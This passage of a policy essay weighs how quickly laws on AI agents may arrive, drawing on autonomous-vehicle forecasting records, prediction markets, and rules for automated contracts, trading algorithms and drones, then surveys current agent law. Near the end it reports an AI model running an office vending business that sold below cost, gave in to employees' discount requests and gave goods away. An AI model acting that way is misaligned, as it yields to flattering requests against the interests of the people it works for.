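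The Kaplan–Meier calculation also treats every country that has not legislated as one that still may. Statisticians use "cure models", named after patients who will never relapse, when some cases may never reach the event being timed. Congress is a plausible example, because companies already operate without a federal statute. Excluding the United States on that judgement lowers the median by two years, to 11.5 years, because two of the remaining four countries had legislated by then.

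Finally, a survival estimate needs events of a single kind, but governments' rules can differ in kind. In April 2024, 13.5 years after Google's announcement and about a month before Britain's act, the Canadian province of British Columbia made it an offence to drive a vehicle at Level 3 or above, except in approved pilots. This is a binding rule on automated driving, but it prohibits what the British act was written to allow.

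## Past forecasts of autonomous vehicle law and how they turned out

People have been putting probabilities on self-driving car laws since 2016, and most of the deadlines have passed, so we can check their accuracy. The largest set of forecasts comes from Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone could give a probability and revise it until the question closed. The company that runs the site grew out of psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School worked with the company on the vehicle questions through the school's Mack Institute.

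The first tournament, in 2016, drew 1,530 forecasters, according to the Mack Institute's *What We Learned, and What’s Next, In Our Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge*. The second ran from July 2017 to August 2018 and drew nearly 1,600, according to Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde's *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*. Most questions were about car sales, batteries and company plans. The table lists the questions about laws and permits, including three that the Mack Institute asked later.

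| Question | Forecasting period | Forecasters | Last forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will any US state pass a law allowing autonomous vehicles on its public roads by the end of 2016? | August–September 2016 | 249 | 80% yes | Yes | 0.08 |
| Will the president sign a law allowing more exemptions from vehicle standards before 2018? | July–December 2017 | 226 | 0% yes | No | 0.00 |
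| How many companies will hold California permits for driverless tests on 1 July 2018? | April–June 2018 | 154 | 95% none | None | under 0.01 |
| Will the president sign a law allowing more exemptions before 2020? | November 2018–December 2019 | 214 | 0.5% yes | No | 0.00 |
| Will a law enabling federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles take its place on the books before 2021? | June–December 2020 | 181 | 0% yes | No | 0.00 |
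| Will such a law be enacted in 2021 or 2022? | June 2020–June 2021 | 137 | 60% yes | No | 0.72 |

The Brier score sums the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome over all possible answers. If a crowd gives probability p to a "yes" that does not happen, its score is 2p². A score of 0 is perfect, always answering 50% scores 0.5, and 2 is the worst possible score.

Most of these scores overstate forecasting skill, because four of the six final forecasts date from the last days before the deadline, when the outcome was nearly clear. Forecasts from months earlier are a better test.

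### What the crowds expected of Congress

NHTSA can exempt a manufacturer from some vehicle standards, for example to sell cars without human controls, but only for 2,500 vehicles a year. A 2017 House bill would have raised the limit to as many as 100,000. That July, forecasters initially gave about a 30% chance that the president would sign an increase by the end of the year. Their estimate briefly reached about 40% when a House committee advanced the bill. The full House passed it in September, but the estimate still drifted down because forecasters thought Congress was too busy with other things. Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* likewise describes attention that year as largely focused on tax cuts.

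For the repeat of the question, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2020, will the U.S. President sign legislation* (2018) gives only the final forecast, 0.5%, but the individual scores give some indication of earlier forecasts. The site ranks forecasters by roughly their own Brier score minus the median participant's, and the best result was −0.276. Since a Brier score can't be below zero, the median must have been at least 0.276 while that person was taking part. Solving 2p² = 0.276 gives p = 37%, so the typical forecaster did about as badly as someone who steadily gave the law a 37% chance, or worse.

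Good Judgment Open asked two questions about federal safety standards, one with a short deadline and one with a long deadline. The short one, *Will legislation enabling the creation of federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles* (2020), ended with the crowd at 0% on the last day of 2020. The long one, *will legislation enabling the creation of federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles* (2020), stopped taking forecasts on 1 July 2021, eighteen months before its deadline, with the crowd at 60%. The best relative score was −0.878, so by the same calculation the typical forecaster did no better than someone who forecast 66% throughout. The long question is the most informative of the six because its crowd could not correct its forecast as the deadline approached.

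A crude rule that uses no knowledge of Congress would have done better. If an event has not happened in T years of waiting, and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens in the next t years is about t / (T + t). The first House bill appeared in July 2017, so in July 2021 the rule gave

1.5 / (4 + 1.5) = 27%

That forecast would have scored 0.15 instead of 0.72.

Professional analysts were also too optimistic. In 2018 Bloomberg New Energy Finance (BNEF), a research firm, expected the passage of the Senate's companion bill to lead to a series of tests across state lines, according to Insurance Journal. The Senate never voted on the bill.

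People seem to have overrated the chance of federal action, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If the early probabilities of 30%, 37% and 66% were all correct and the three outcomes were independent, there was still about a 15% chance (0.70 × 0.63 × 0.34) that Congress would pass nothing. The actual chance would have been higher, because a Congress that is stuck on one version of a bill is likely to be stuck on the next.

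### States and their agencies

Crowd forecasters did not underestimate state legislatures, at least on the one question that tested this. Good Judgment Open's *will any US state enact legislation that allows autonomous vehicles to operate* opened on 12 August 2016 and was resolved on 29 September, when California's governor signed a law allowing autonomous vehicles on some state roads.

The wording made "yes" easy to reach. A law in any state would do, even one that allowed only tests. If each of the fifty states had had just a 3% chance of passing such a law in those months, the chance that at least one did would have been

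1 − 0.97^50 = 78%

The crowd could therefore arrive at 80% without insight into any particular legislature. A forecast about one named state would have been much harder to make, but more useful to someone trying to predict what Germany will do.

Forecasters overestimated how quickly California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) would grant permits for driverless vehicles. The state's rules for driverless testing took effect on 2 April 2018. Two companies had applied for permits when a forecasting question about the permits opened later that month, and the crowd gave about a 70% chance that one to three companies would hold one by July. The DMV had granted none by then, and most forecasters did not predict this until June. They had allowed too little time between a rule's arrival and its first use, a gap that had a median of 22 months in the five countries' records.

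Kapoor and colleagues found a similar drift in the tournament as a whole. Crowds were optimistic about progress in the first half of six of the eight autonomous vehicle questions, and later turned pessimistic in five of those six. The organisers judge that the community did quite well overall. That was true by the deadline, but the consensus matched the outcome from the beginning in only five of the 17 questions. The leading forecaster's average Brier score was 0.165, against a median of 0.401 (lower is better). But these scores cover everything from Tesla deliveries to hydrogen stations, and nobody has published a separate score for questions about law.

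In a later journal article, *Peering into a crystal ball*, Kapoor and Wilde (2023) found that people who revised their beliefs as relevant news came in made better forecasts, whatever their experience or expertise. The advantage shrank when uncertainty was high. This is discouraging for long-range forecasts of legislation, where there may be no relevant news for years.

### Mistaking a law for a service

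Forecasters also had to judge whether companies would wait for laws before launching services. In November 2017 the tournament's organisers asked whether Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018. The crowd's forecast started at about 75% and fell to 15% in January. Sceptics cited legal liability, uncertainty and public mistrust. The organisers resolved the question as "yes" in March. They counted a programme for selected early riders, and a Waymo employee could be in the car but not in the driver's seat, so some sceptics may have misjudged the question's wording rather than Waymo.

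Another question was whether Audi would sell or lease a car with its Level 3 traffic jam system before 20 July 2018. The crowd's forecast never rose above 20%, partly because forecasters thought more regulation had to come first. They were right. Germany had passed its Level 3 act a year earlier, but the UN standard that made the act usable was still more than two years away. The assumption that law comes first held for a Level 3 car that a manufacturer wanted to sell internationally, but not for a taxi service in Arizona.

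BNEF relied on the same assumption in its 2018 comparison of countries. It judged that self-driving cars had the clearest path to sale in the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea and Singapore, and put these countries ahead of the United States because Congress had not replaced the patchwork of state rules. The comparison predicted national statutes well. Germany passed a law allowing driverless operation in 2021 and Britain did so in 2024, while the United States still has no federal act. It was much worse at predicting where the cars would appear. Germany did approve a Level 3 car in 2021, but Britain has yet to authorise any self-driving car, and driverless taxis have carried American passengers since 2020. BNEF's case for Britain rested partly on four cities allowing public trials, which turned out to be a poor guide to when services would start.

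A much-repeated prediction of 3.5 million self-driving vehicles on US roads by 2025 was about technology and sales, so it is no use for judging how well people predict law. If it meant cars that drive themselves, it was far too high. At 10,000 miles a year each, such a fleet would cover 35 billion miles annually, whereas Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California in almost three years. If it included cars that only assist the driver, it may have come true early.

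### Official target dates

Australia missed the date it had set for its national Automated Vehicle Safety Law. *Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanenblatt, Dorman and colleagues, 2026), published by the law firm Dentons, reports that as of its 2023 edition the law was expected to start by 2026. In November 2025, transport ministers agreed instead to allow conditional deployment in selected locations from 2027, with full national readiness to follow. The delay is therefore at least a year, and the ministers now promise less for 2027 than they had planned for 2026.

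The main obstacle is that the eight states and territories write their own road rules and have to change them together. Tanenblatt and colleagues also describe the delay as a deliberate policy, which Rinehart would support, of waiting to see how the technology develops and what other countries do, particularly the United States. But a government that had planned to wait would probably not have aimed for 2026, so the policy may partly be an explanation given after the deadline was missed.

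Other official targets are too vague to score. In 2017 China wanted half of all new vehicles to have "some automation" by 2020, and South Korea planned to have autonomous vehicles on sale by the same year. China's target didn't specify a level of automation, so cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead could have met it.

The dates that governments announce for unfinished work are best read as the earliest plausible ones. Britain's Law Commissions missed theirs by less than a month, and Australia missed its by a year or more. The same caution applies to Britain's target of late 2027 for its full framework and NHTSA's target of January 2029 for its behaviour rules. Dates that follow from a fixed procedure, such as the end of January 2027 for UN Regulation 185, deserve more trust. But even a date written into law can move, as when the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for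 high-risk systems.

### Odds on the 2026 vehicle bill

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 began in early January as a draft by Republican Bob Latta and Democrat Debbie Dingell, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted against the text, but said she believed a bipartisan law would come.

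Forecasts of its chances in 2026 differed enormously:

| Forecaster | Date | Chance of becoming law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GovTrack, a website that follows bills | 14 May | 3% |
| Kalshi, a prediction market | 22 May | 19% |
| Polymarket, a prediction market | May | 62% |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting company | 2026 | 1% |

The GovTrack and Kalshi figures come from Improve the News' *Will Federal Autonomous Vehicle Legislation be Passed by 2027?* (2026), and the Polymarket figure comes from Prediction Hunt's *Self Drive Act Hits 42% to Pass in 2026 After 18-Point Surge* (2026). The 42% in that headline is the average of Polymarket's 62% and the 22% that Kalshi showed at the time, not a forecast from either market.

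On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 22 cents implies a probability of about 22%. At the prices in May, a trader could have bought "yes" on Kalshi for 22 cents and "no" on Polymarket for 38 cents. One of the two would pay $1 whatever Congress did, so the trader would have spent 60 cents and made a profit of 40 cents, before fees. Such a gap closes quickly in a busy market, but it can last if the two contracts define "yes" differently or if there is too little money in the market to make the trade worthwhile.

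Accrue (2026), which reposts Polymarket's prices, showed the bill at 50% when traders had exchanged only $28 on it. One person with a few dollars could have moved that price, so it should not be treated as a forecast.

The forecast also depended on which law would count as a "yes", because Congress was working on several vehicle bills at once. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill, includes provisions on automated commercial vehicles that resemble parts of the SELF DRIVE Act. A separate car safety bill largely left out autonomous vehicles. FutureSearch (2026) gave a 1% chance to a law, enacted before 3 January 2027, that would create a federal safety-case framework and override state rules. It did not count the truck provisions, so the forecast could resolve "no" even if Congress passed its first substantial law on autonomous vehicles.

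The bill had not become law by early December, and it lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so FutureSearch's figure is now about right. For the next Congress, the crude rule used above gives

2 / (9.5 + 2) = 17%

The true chance of a federal law might be higher, because autonomous vehicles have moved from testing to real operations since the 2018 attempt, as the Eno Center for Transportation notes. But Eno expects both supporters and opponents of such a law to cite those operations as evidence.

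None of these odds measures the chance of federal rules of conduct, because the rules Claims Journal reported on in July don't require a new act of Congress.

### Odds on AI legislation

The nearest equivalent for AI is a RAND Forecasting Initiative question on whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation substantively regulating AI systems or their development before 2026. The final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. As with the vehicle questions, an accurate forecast at the deadline is little evidence of how well the crowd could forecast a year ahead.

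The question's wording is more useful than the number. To count, a law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as mandatory safety standards or prohibited uses. Executive orders and agency regulations under existing law did not count, so an agency could write detailed rules for AI agents and the answer would still be "no". The RAND Forecasting Initiative also excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, because it regulates what people publish rather than AI systems.

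Market prices are of little help. Accrue's list put a chip export-control bill at 61%, but on only $46 of trading, and the bill covers where hardware goes, not how software behaves. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a broader AI framework, released in June 2026 by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, that would override state laws for three years. Preemption has held up the vehicle bills since 2017, so bipartisan sponsorship is weak evidence that the AI framework will pass.

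A question about whether any OECD country will ban AI agents would have the same weakness as the 2016 question about American states. The OECD has 38 members, so the probability could be fairly high just because so many legislatures might act. A ban in one country would also be weak evidence about Germany, and a narrow ban could resolve the question as yes even if no one had written a rule for how a lawful agent must behave.

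## Earlier rules for automated contracts, trading algorithms and drones

Lawmakers wrote rules for computers that form contracts and trade shares before they wrote any for self-driving cars, which they regulated at about the same time as drones. If the rules for each kind of machine came in a similar order and at a similar pace, self-driving cars are a reasonable reference class for AI agents. Otherwise, a forecaster has to decide which machine is most like an AI agent.

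### Contracts that nobody read

By the mid-1970s, companies' computers were ordering goods from one another by electronic message. A contract needs two parties who intend to agree, and it was unclear whether anyone had intended to agree if no person had seen the order. The standard American answer comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that takes effect only in states that enact it. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

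The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. According to the official comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine.

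Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it resulted from that person's act. Under the comments, this includes acts of the person's electronic agent. In their example, a company programs a computer to reorder goods when stock runs low, and the computer issues a purchase order in the company's name. The order is the company's, just as if an employee had typed it. The commissioners reasoned that a program is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. That definition covers today's shopping agents without amendment.

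Only one provision comes close to regulating how the machine behaves. If a customer means to order 100 items from a website but types 1,000, and the seller's system gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, the customer can cancel the order by promptly notifying the seller and returning the goods unused. The seller cannot exclude this right by contract. A confirmation screen is enough to avoid the problem, so sellers have a reason to add one, though the section does not require it. The section does not cover a mistake by the electronic agent itself, which generally falls under the ordinary law of mistake.

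The act came about because businesses wanted to be rid of laws written for paper, not because of an accident. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep cancelled cheques. California enacted its version in September 1999, two months after the commissioners approved the text, and it applied from January 2000. According to ACC, an association of company lawyers, states adopted the act much faster than the commissioners' earlier commercial code, which took nearly ten years to win similar acceptance. Bennett Moses's classification, together with Dickinson's point about organised interests, would predict this speed, since the act removed an obstacle for companies and imposed almost nothing on them.

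Germany reached the same result without a special statute. In a 2012 ruling on a dispute over a flight booked on an airline's website, the Federal Court of Justice held that the company using the booking system, not the computer, makes the legal declaration.

### The United Nations text of 2024

The American act assumes that the person who relies on a program also controls it. But someone who uses an AI service may have had no part in building or running it, and may be surprised by what it does. The UN Commission on International Trade Law took up the problem in 2018 after a proposal from Czechia, and adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024.

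The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), explains in its guide to the new law that its earlier rules were designed for systems that the contracting parties, or people working for them, programmed or operated. Article 7 of the new law attributes a system's action by any procedure the parties have agreed. If they have not agreed one, it attributes the action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists factors for identifying that person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result does not change who the action is attributed to.

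Article 8, which countries may leave out, protects users from some unexpected actions by their agents. Suppose a household tells its agent to buy one washing machine and the agent orders forty. The seller could not hold the household to the order if the household could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the household did not expect it.

The Model Law contains no rules on how an automated system must behave. Article 2 leaves the system's design and operation to other law, and the guide leaves intact any claim the user may have against the system's provider. Article 10 is the closest equivalent to the one-sentence clauses that import the traffic code. Under it, people who break a legal rule generally cannot excuse themselves on the ground that they used an automated system.

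Six years of work have not yet produced binding law in any country that the commission lists. UNCITRAL's (2026) table of enactments, published in September, has no column for the 2024 text, which suggests that few countries, if any, have adopted it, although the table may be out of date. Germany never enacted the commission's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce either, though more than ninety other states did. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting terms for the European Law Institute that businesses could put in their contracts. These terms would be soft law, binding only on parties that sign them.

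### Trading algorithms and the broker at the gate

Computer-generated trading was common enough by October 1987 for investigators to examine its part in that month's stock market crash. The New York Stock Exchange then restricted some computerised trades on volatile days until 2007. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the first general federal rule on the risks of automated orders.

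Only brokers may trade directly on an exchange, but some had let customers send orders under the broker's identity without passing through the broker's checks. This was called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent orders worth

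1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

The rule requires every broker with market access to run automatic checks on each order before it reaches the exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like errors. With limited exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, had compared naked access to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license" (Langton, 2010, *SEC bans 'unfiltered' access to markets*).

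The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, more than three months before the "flash crash" of 6 May, when share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. The crash strengthened the case for the rule. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, about 17 months after the proposal, although the SEC gave them until November for some requirements.

Drafting was quick partly because the SEC did not have to choose the numbers. Each broker sets its own limits, and the law requires that they exist and work. This avoids the difficulty engineers had with "sufficient distance", but a broker can set a limit and fail to connect it to anything that enforces it.

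The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital's trading system malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. When Knight installed new software on the eight servers that routed its orders, a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once activated it. The old code no longer kept count of the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending more orders after the original ones had been filled.

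In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's systems turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

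The SEC's main charge was that Knight lacked adequate controls, including any procedure for halting the router. The duty to have these controls falls on the owner. But the SEC also found that Knight had violated the agency's short-selling rules, which apply to an order whether a person or a program places it. General rules on market conduct thus already covered the machine, much as Dickinson would expect.

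The EU's rules are more detailed. Its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, known as MiFID II, and a Commission regulation under it have applied since 3 January 2018. Firms that use trading algorithms must

- test them before use, separately from the live system, and check that they work with each exchange's systems,
- stress-test their systems every year with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months,
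- cap the price, value and number of orders, and monitor trading with alerts that appear within five seconds, and
- have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

Most of these are duties on firms, but one provision regulates what an algorithm does in the market. A firm whose algorithm acts as a market maker, continually offering both to buy and to sell, must keep doing so for at least half of the trading day, unless circumstances are exceptional. Without this rule, algorithms could withdraw when other traders needed them.

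MiFID II took more than six years to apply after the Commission proposed it in October 2011, including a one-year postponement. Germany's government approved a bill on high-frequency trading in September 2012, and the act came into force in May 2013. It required firms to have a licence and controls on their algorithms, and to label the orders that algorithms generated. The government approved the bill eight weeks after Knight's loss, too soon for the loss to have prompted it. As with driverless vehicles in 2021, German legislators wrote national rules while a slower European process continued.

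A proposal can also fail to become a rule. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, proposed limits, testing and registration for automated traders. It also wanted firms to keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Trading firms objected because they regard that code as their most valuable secret. A revised version in 2016 did not settle the dispute, and in June 2020 the agency withdrew the proposal and replaced it with three broad principles that require exchanges, not traders, to manage the risks. By then, firms trading shares had been under the SEC's rule for nine years.

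### Drones within and beyond sight

Unlike trading firms, American drone companies needed permission before they could start. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first authorised unmanned aircraft in civilian airspace in 1990 and later insisted that commercial flights needed case-by-case approval. In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia to film a promotional video, and the FAA sought a $10,000 penalty. A judge dismissed the case in March 2014 because he found no binding rule against the flight. That November the National Transportation Safety Board overruled him, holding that a drone is an aircraft and is subject to the general ban on careless or reckless flying.

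In 2012, Congress first directed the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The statute required a final rule on small drones within 18 months of a planning document, so the deadline was August 2014 if the FAA delivered the plan on time. The agency issued the rule in June 2016, 22 months after that date, and it took effect that August, 54 months after the statute was enacted.

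The rule mainly governs conduct, and it sets numerical limits. A drone weighing less than 55 pounds may fly at up to 100 miles per hour and generally no higher than 400 feet. The FAA had recommended the same height limit to model aircraft hobbyists in 1981, so this soft law took 35 years to become binding. But the rule applies to the human pilot, who needs a certificate and must keep the drone in sight. The FAA later added a requirement for the machine itself. Most drones must broadcast their identity and position, which the agency has enforced since March 2024.

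A pilot who keeps the drone in sight can follow aviation's long-standing rule to see and avoid other aircraft. When the drone flies out of sight, its own equipment has to detect other aircraft, and someone must decide how well it has to do so. Removing the human observer made the rule much harder to write, as it did for Level 4 driving.

In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and sixteen months after the proposal to finish them. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025, almost a year late. It would hold companies responsible instead of individual pilots and require drones to detect and give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects such rules to enable routine deliveries, inspections and emergency work.

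The FAA missed its final deadline of 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the rule was still under federal review five months after its submission. Gayed (2026), in *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*, counted 143 days that the rule had spent at the White House office that reviews regulations. This long outside review fits McGarity's account of ossification better than the short review of Britain's permit rules does.

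### Which of these is most like an AI agent

| Machine (US) | In use by | First binding rules | Years | What prompted them | What they govern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers that form contracts | mid-1970s | January 2000, in California | about 25 | doubts about validity | whose act it is |
| Trading algorithms | 1987 | July 2011 | at least 24 | customers bypassing brokers' checks | the broker's controls |
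| Small drones | 1990 | August 2016 | 26 | an order from Congress to open the airspace | flying, through duties on the pilot |

The three lags look alike mostly because of their starting dates. Contract law took about five years if measured from the first online shops in the mid-1990s. Counting the New York exchange's restrictions would shorten the trading lag to a few years as well. Vehicles look no quicker when measured from first use, because a German research van was driving itself in the 1980s, some thirty years before Germany's first statute. The time from first use is therefore a poor basis for a forecast.

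The time from an official proposal or statutory order is more informative, and it varies with who has to act. An existing regulator with power over licensed firms took 17 months for trading. The FAA took 54 months after a statute, well over the 22-month median for vehicles, and the EU took more than six years. No single disaster prompted any of the three American rules.

Drones have the most in common with self-driving cars. Both can injure bystanders, both need permission to operate, and both require new rules to replace those that rely on a human's eyesight. Forecasters could use the record of how laws for self-driving cars developed to predict drone law, with few changes.

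AI agents already fall within the 1999 definition of an electronic agent, so contract law is the closest match for deciding who legally made a purchase. But it has produced almost no rules of conduct in more than 25 years, so it is little help in predicting them.

For rules of conduct, trading algorithms are the closest match to AI agents. Both act through accounts, make contracts at high speed and can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices. Firms also used trading algorithms without prior approval. If rules for AI agents follow the same path, the first detailed ones will mostly require companies to set spending limits, test their software and be able to stop it.

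AI agents differ from trading algorithms in ways that would probably slow the rules down. A trading algorithm does one kind of task, and its exposure can be measured in dollars, but an agent that also sends messages and changes files can do harm that no spending limit would prevent. Knight bore most of the losses from its own error, while an AI agent's mistake may harm its user or a stranger. Most importantly, every order on a stock exchange passes through a licensed broker, so the SEC could impose the duty on brokers. Agents that buy goods on the open internet have no equivalent gatekeeper, although payment companies and the agents' providers could fill part of that role.

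## Rules for general-purpose AI agents so far

As of December 2026, none of the countries compared here has a detailed, binding rule on how a general-purpose AI agent (one that plans and acts across many kinds of task) must behave when it buys things or operates computers for someone. The law that applies to agents is mostly older or broader law. Courts and regulators have added one American appeal ruling, a European proposal and a lot of guidance, much of it Chinese.

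### Whose access it is when an agent uses a website

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began because Perplexity's agent did not identify itself. The agent is an optional assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can, for example, find a product on Amazon. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the shop, and a string naming the assistant would have let Amazon block it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to send one. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted on 4 August.

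The appeal depended on how the assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions. The user's browser then sends the request to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as a person and held that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so either the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. They relied on the Supreme Court's 2021 definition of access as entering a system, and decided that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. They concluded that the user had accessed them. SCC Online's *AI assistant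 or user?* (2026) adds that the judges reached the same result under California's computer crime statute, although it defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer.

Earlier cases were of limited help to the judges. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but that court focused on authorisation and assumed access. In 2022 a lower court declined to extend liability to a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers, but Perplexity's assistant does more than that. The judges also considered that, under Amazon's reading, customers who asked Perplexity for help might be criminals too, and they doubted that Congress had wanted that.

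Bennett Moses thought courts could settle this kind of uncertainty, over how an old rule applies to a new machine, in one judgment. The Ninth Circuit ruled nine months after Amazon's complaint, but it settled rather little. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and Ropes & Gray points out that an agent which contacts a shop directly from its provider's servers might get a different answer. An agent that needs less direction from its user might too.

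Websites can also enforce their terms of service. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's scraping of LinkedIn's public pages was not access without authorisation, but LinkedIn still obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction because hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon could try something similar, although the shoppers who agreed to its terms are its customers, and it may not want to sue them.

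Retailers, airlines, news publishers and civil liberties groups all filed briefs in the case, which gives some idea of who expects to be affected. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the institute and the ACLU had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, and the case continued in the lower court without an injunction (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

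For agents that run in the user's own browser, the ruling works much like a permission rule, because using one on a site that has banned it is probably not hacking. Under the same ruling, someone who sends an agent into a stranger's account would presumably be liable for hacking as if they had typed the password themselves. The ruling doesn't settle whether an agent must identify itself to a website, which is what Amazon originally wanted. The EU's transparency duty doesn't require this either, because it makes chatbots identify themselves only to people.

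### Who answers for the damage

In 2025, California's legislature barred companies from defending a lawsuit by arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that companies can still raise other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the plaintiff's own fault.

Suppose a company's agent answers complaints and deletes a customer's account by mistake. Under the statute, the company can no longer argue in its defence that the program acted autonomously. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the customer had typed the wrong account number. The customer also still needs a legal claim, such as negligence or a defective product, because the statute is a narrow liability rule that removes a defence without creating a new right to sue.

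Ordinary agency law already covers some of the questions that AI agents raise. An employer is generally liable for what employees do within the scope of their job, and a business can be bound by "apparent authority" if its own words or conduct led a customer to reasonably believe that someone could act for it. If a shop's website says its AI agent can approve refunds, a court could well hold the shop to a refund that the agent should not have approved. Contracts made by software have had legal effect in the United States since the electronic commerce statutes of 1999 and 2000.

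Much here depends on which accounts the company let the agent use, what instructions it gave, and how it presented the agent to customers before anything went wrong. Baker McKenzie therefore advises companies to document the limits of an agent's authority and keep logs. This is sensible, but under current law nobody tells a company where to set those limits, and a court reviews them after something has gone wrong.

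The federal government has so far also relied on existing criminal law. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Department of Justice to give priority to prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, but does not change what counts as an offence.

Baker McKenzie's advice, written weeks before the appeal court's August ruling, cited the injunction against Perplexity as a sign that a user's permission may not be enough to let an agent access a website. The injunction was already on hold pending the appeal, and the ruling made that reading much harder to defend, at least under the anti-hacking act.

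### An AI Act written before agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it lost money over the month. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. At one point it offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Results in the office improved considerably when Anthropic used newer models and added a second agent as chief executive. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, though, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

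Very little in the EU's AI Act would have applied to this machine in Europe. Most agents are "AI systems" under the act, whose definition covers machines that work with varying levels of autonomy and infer how to produce outputs. But most of the act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU product laws, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. Software that sorts university applications could fall within a listed area, but the same software used to order snacks does not.

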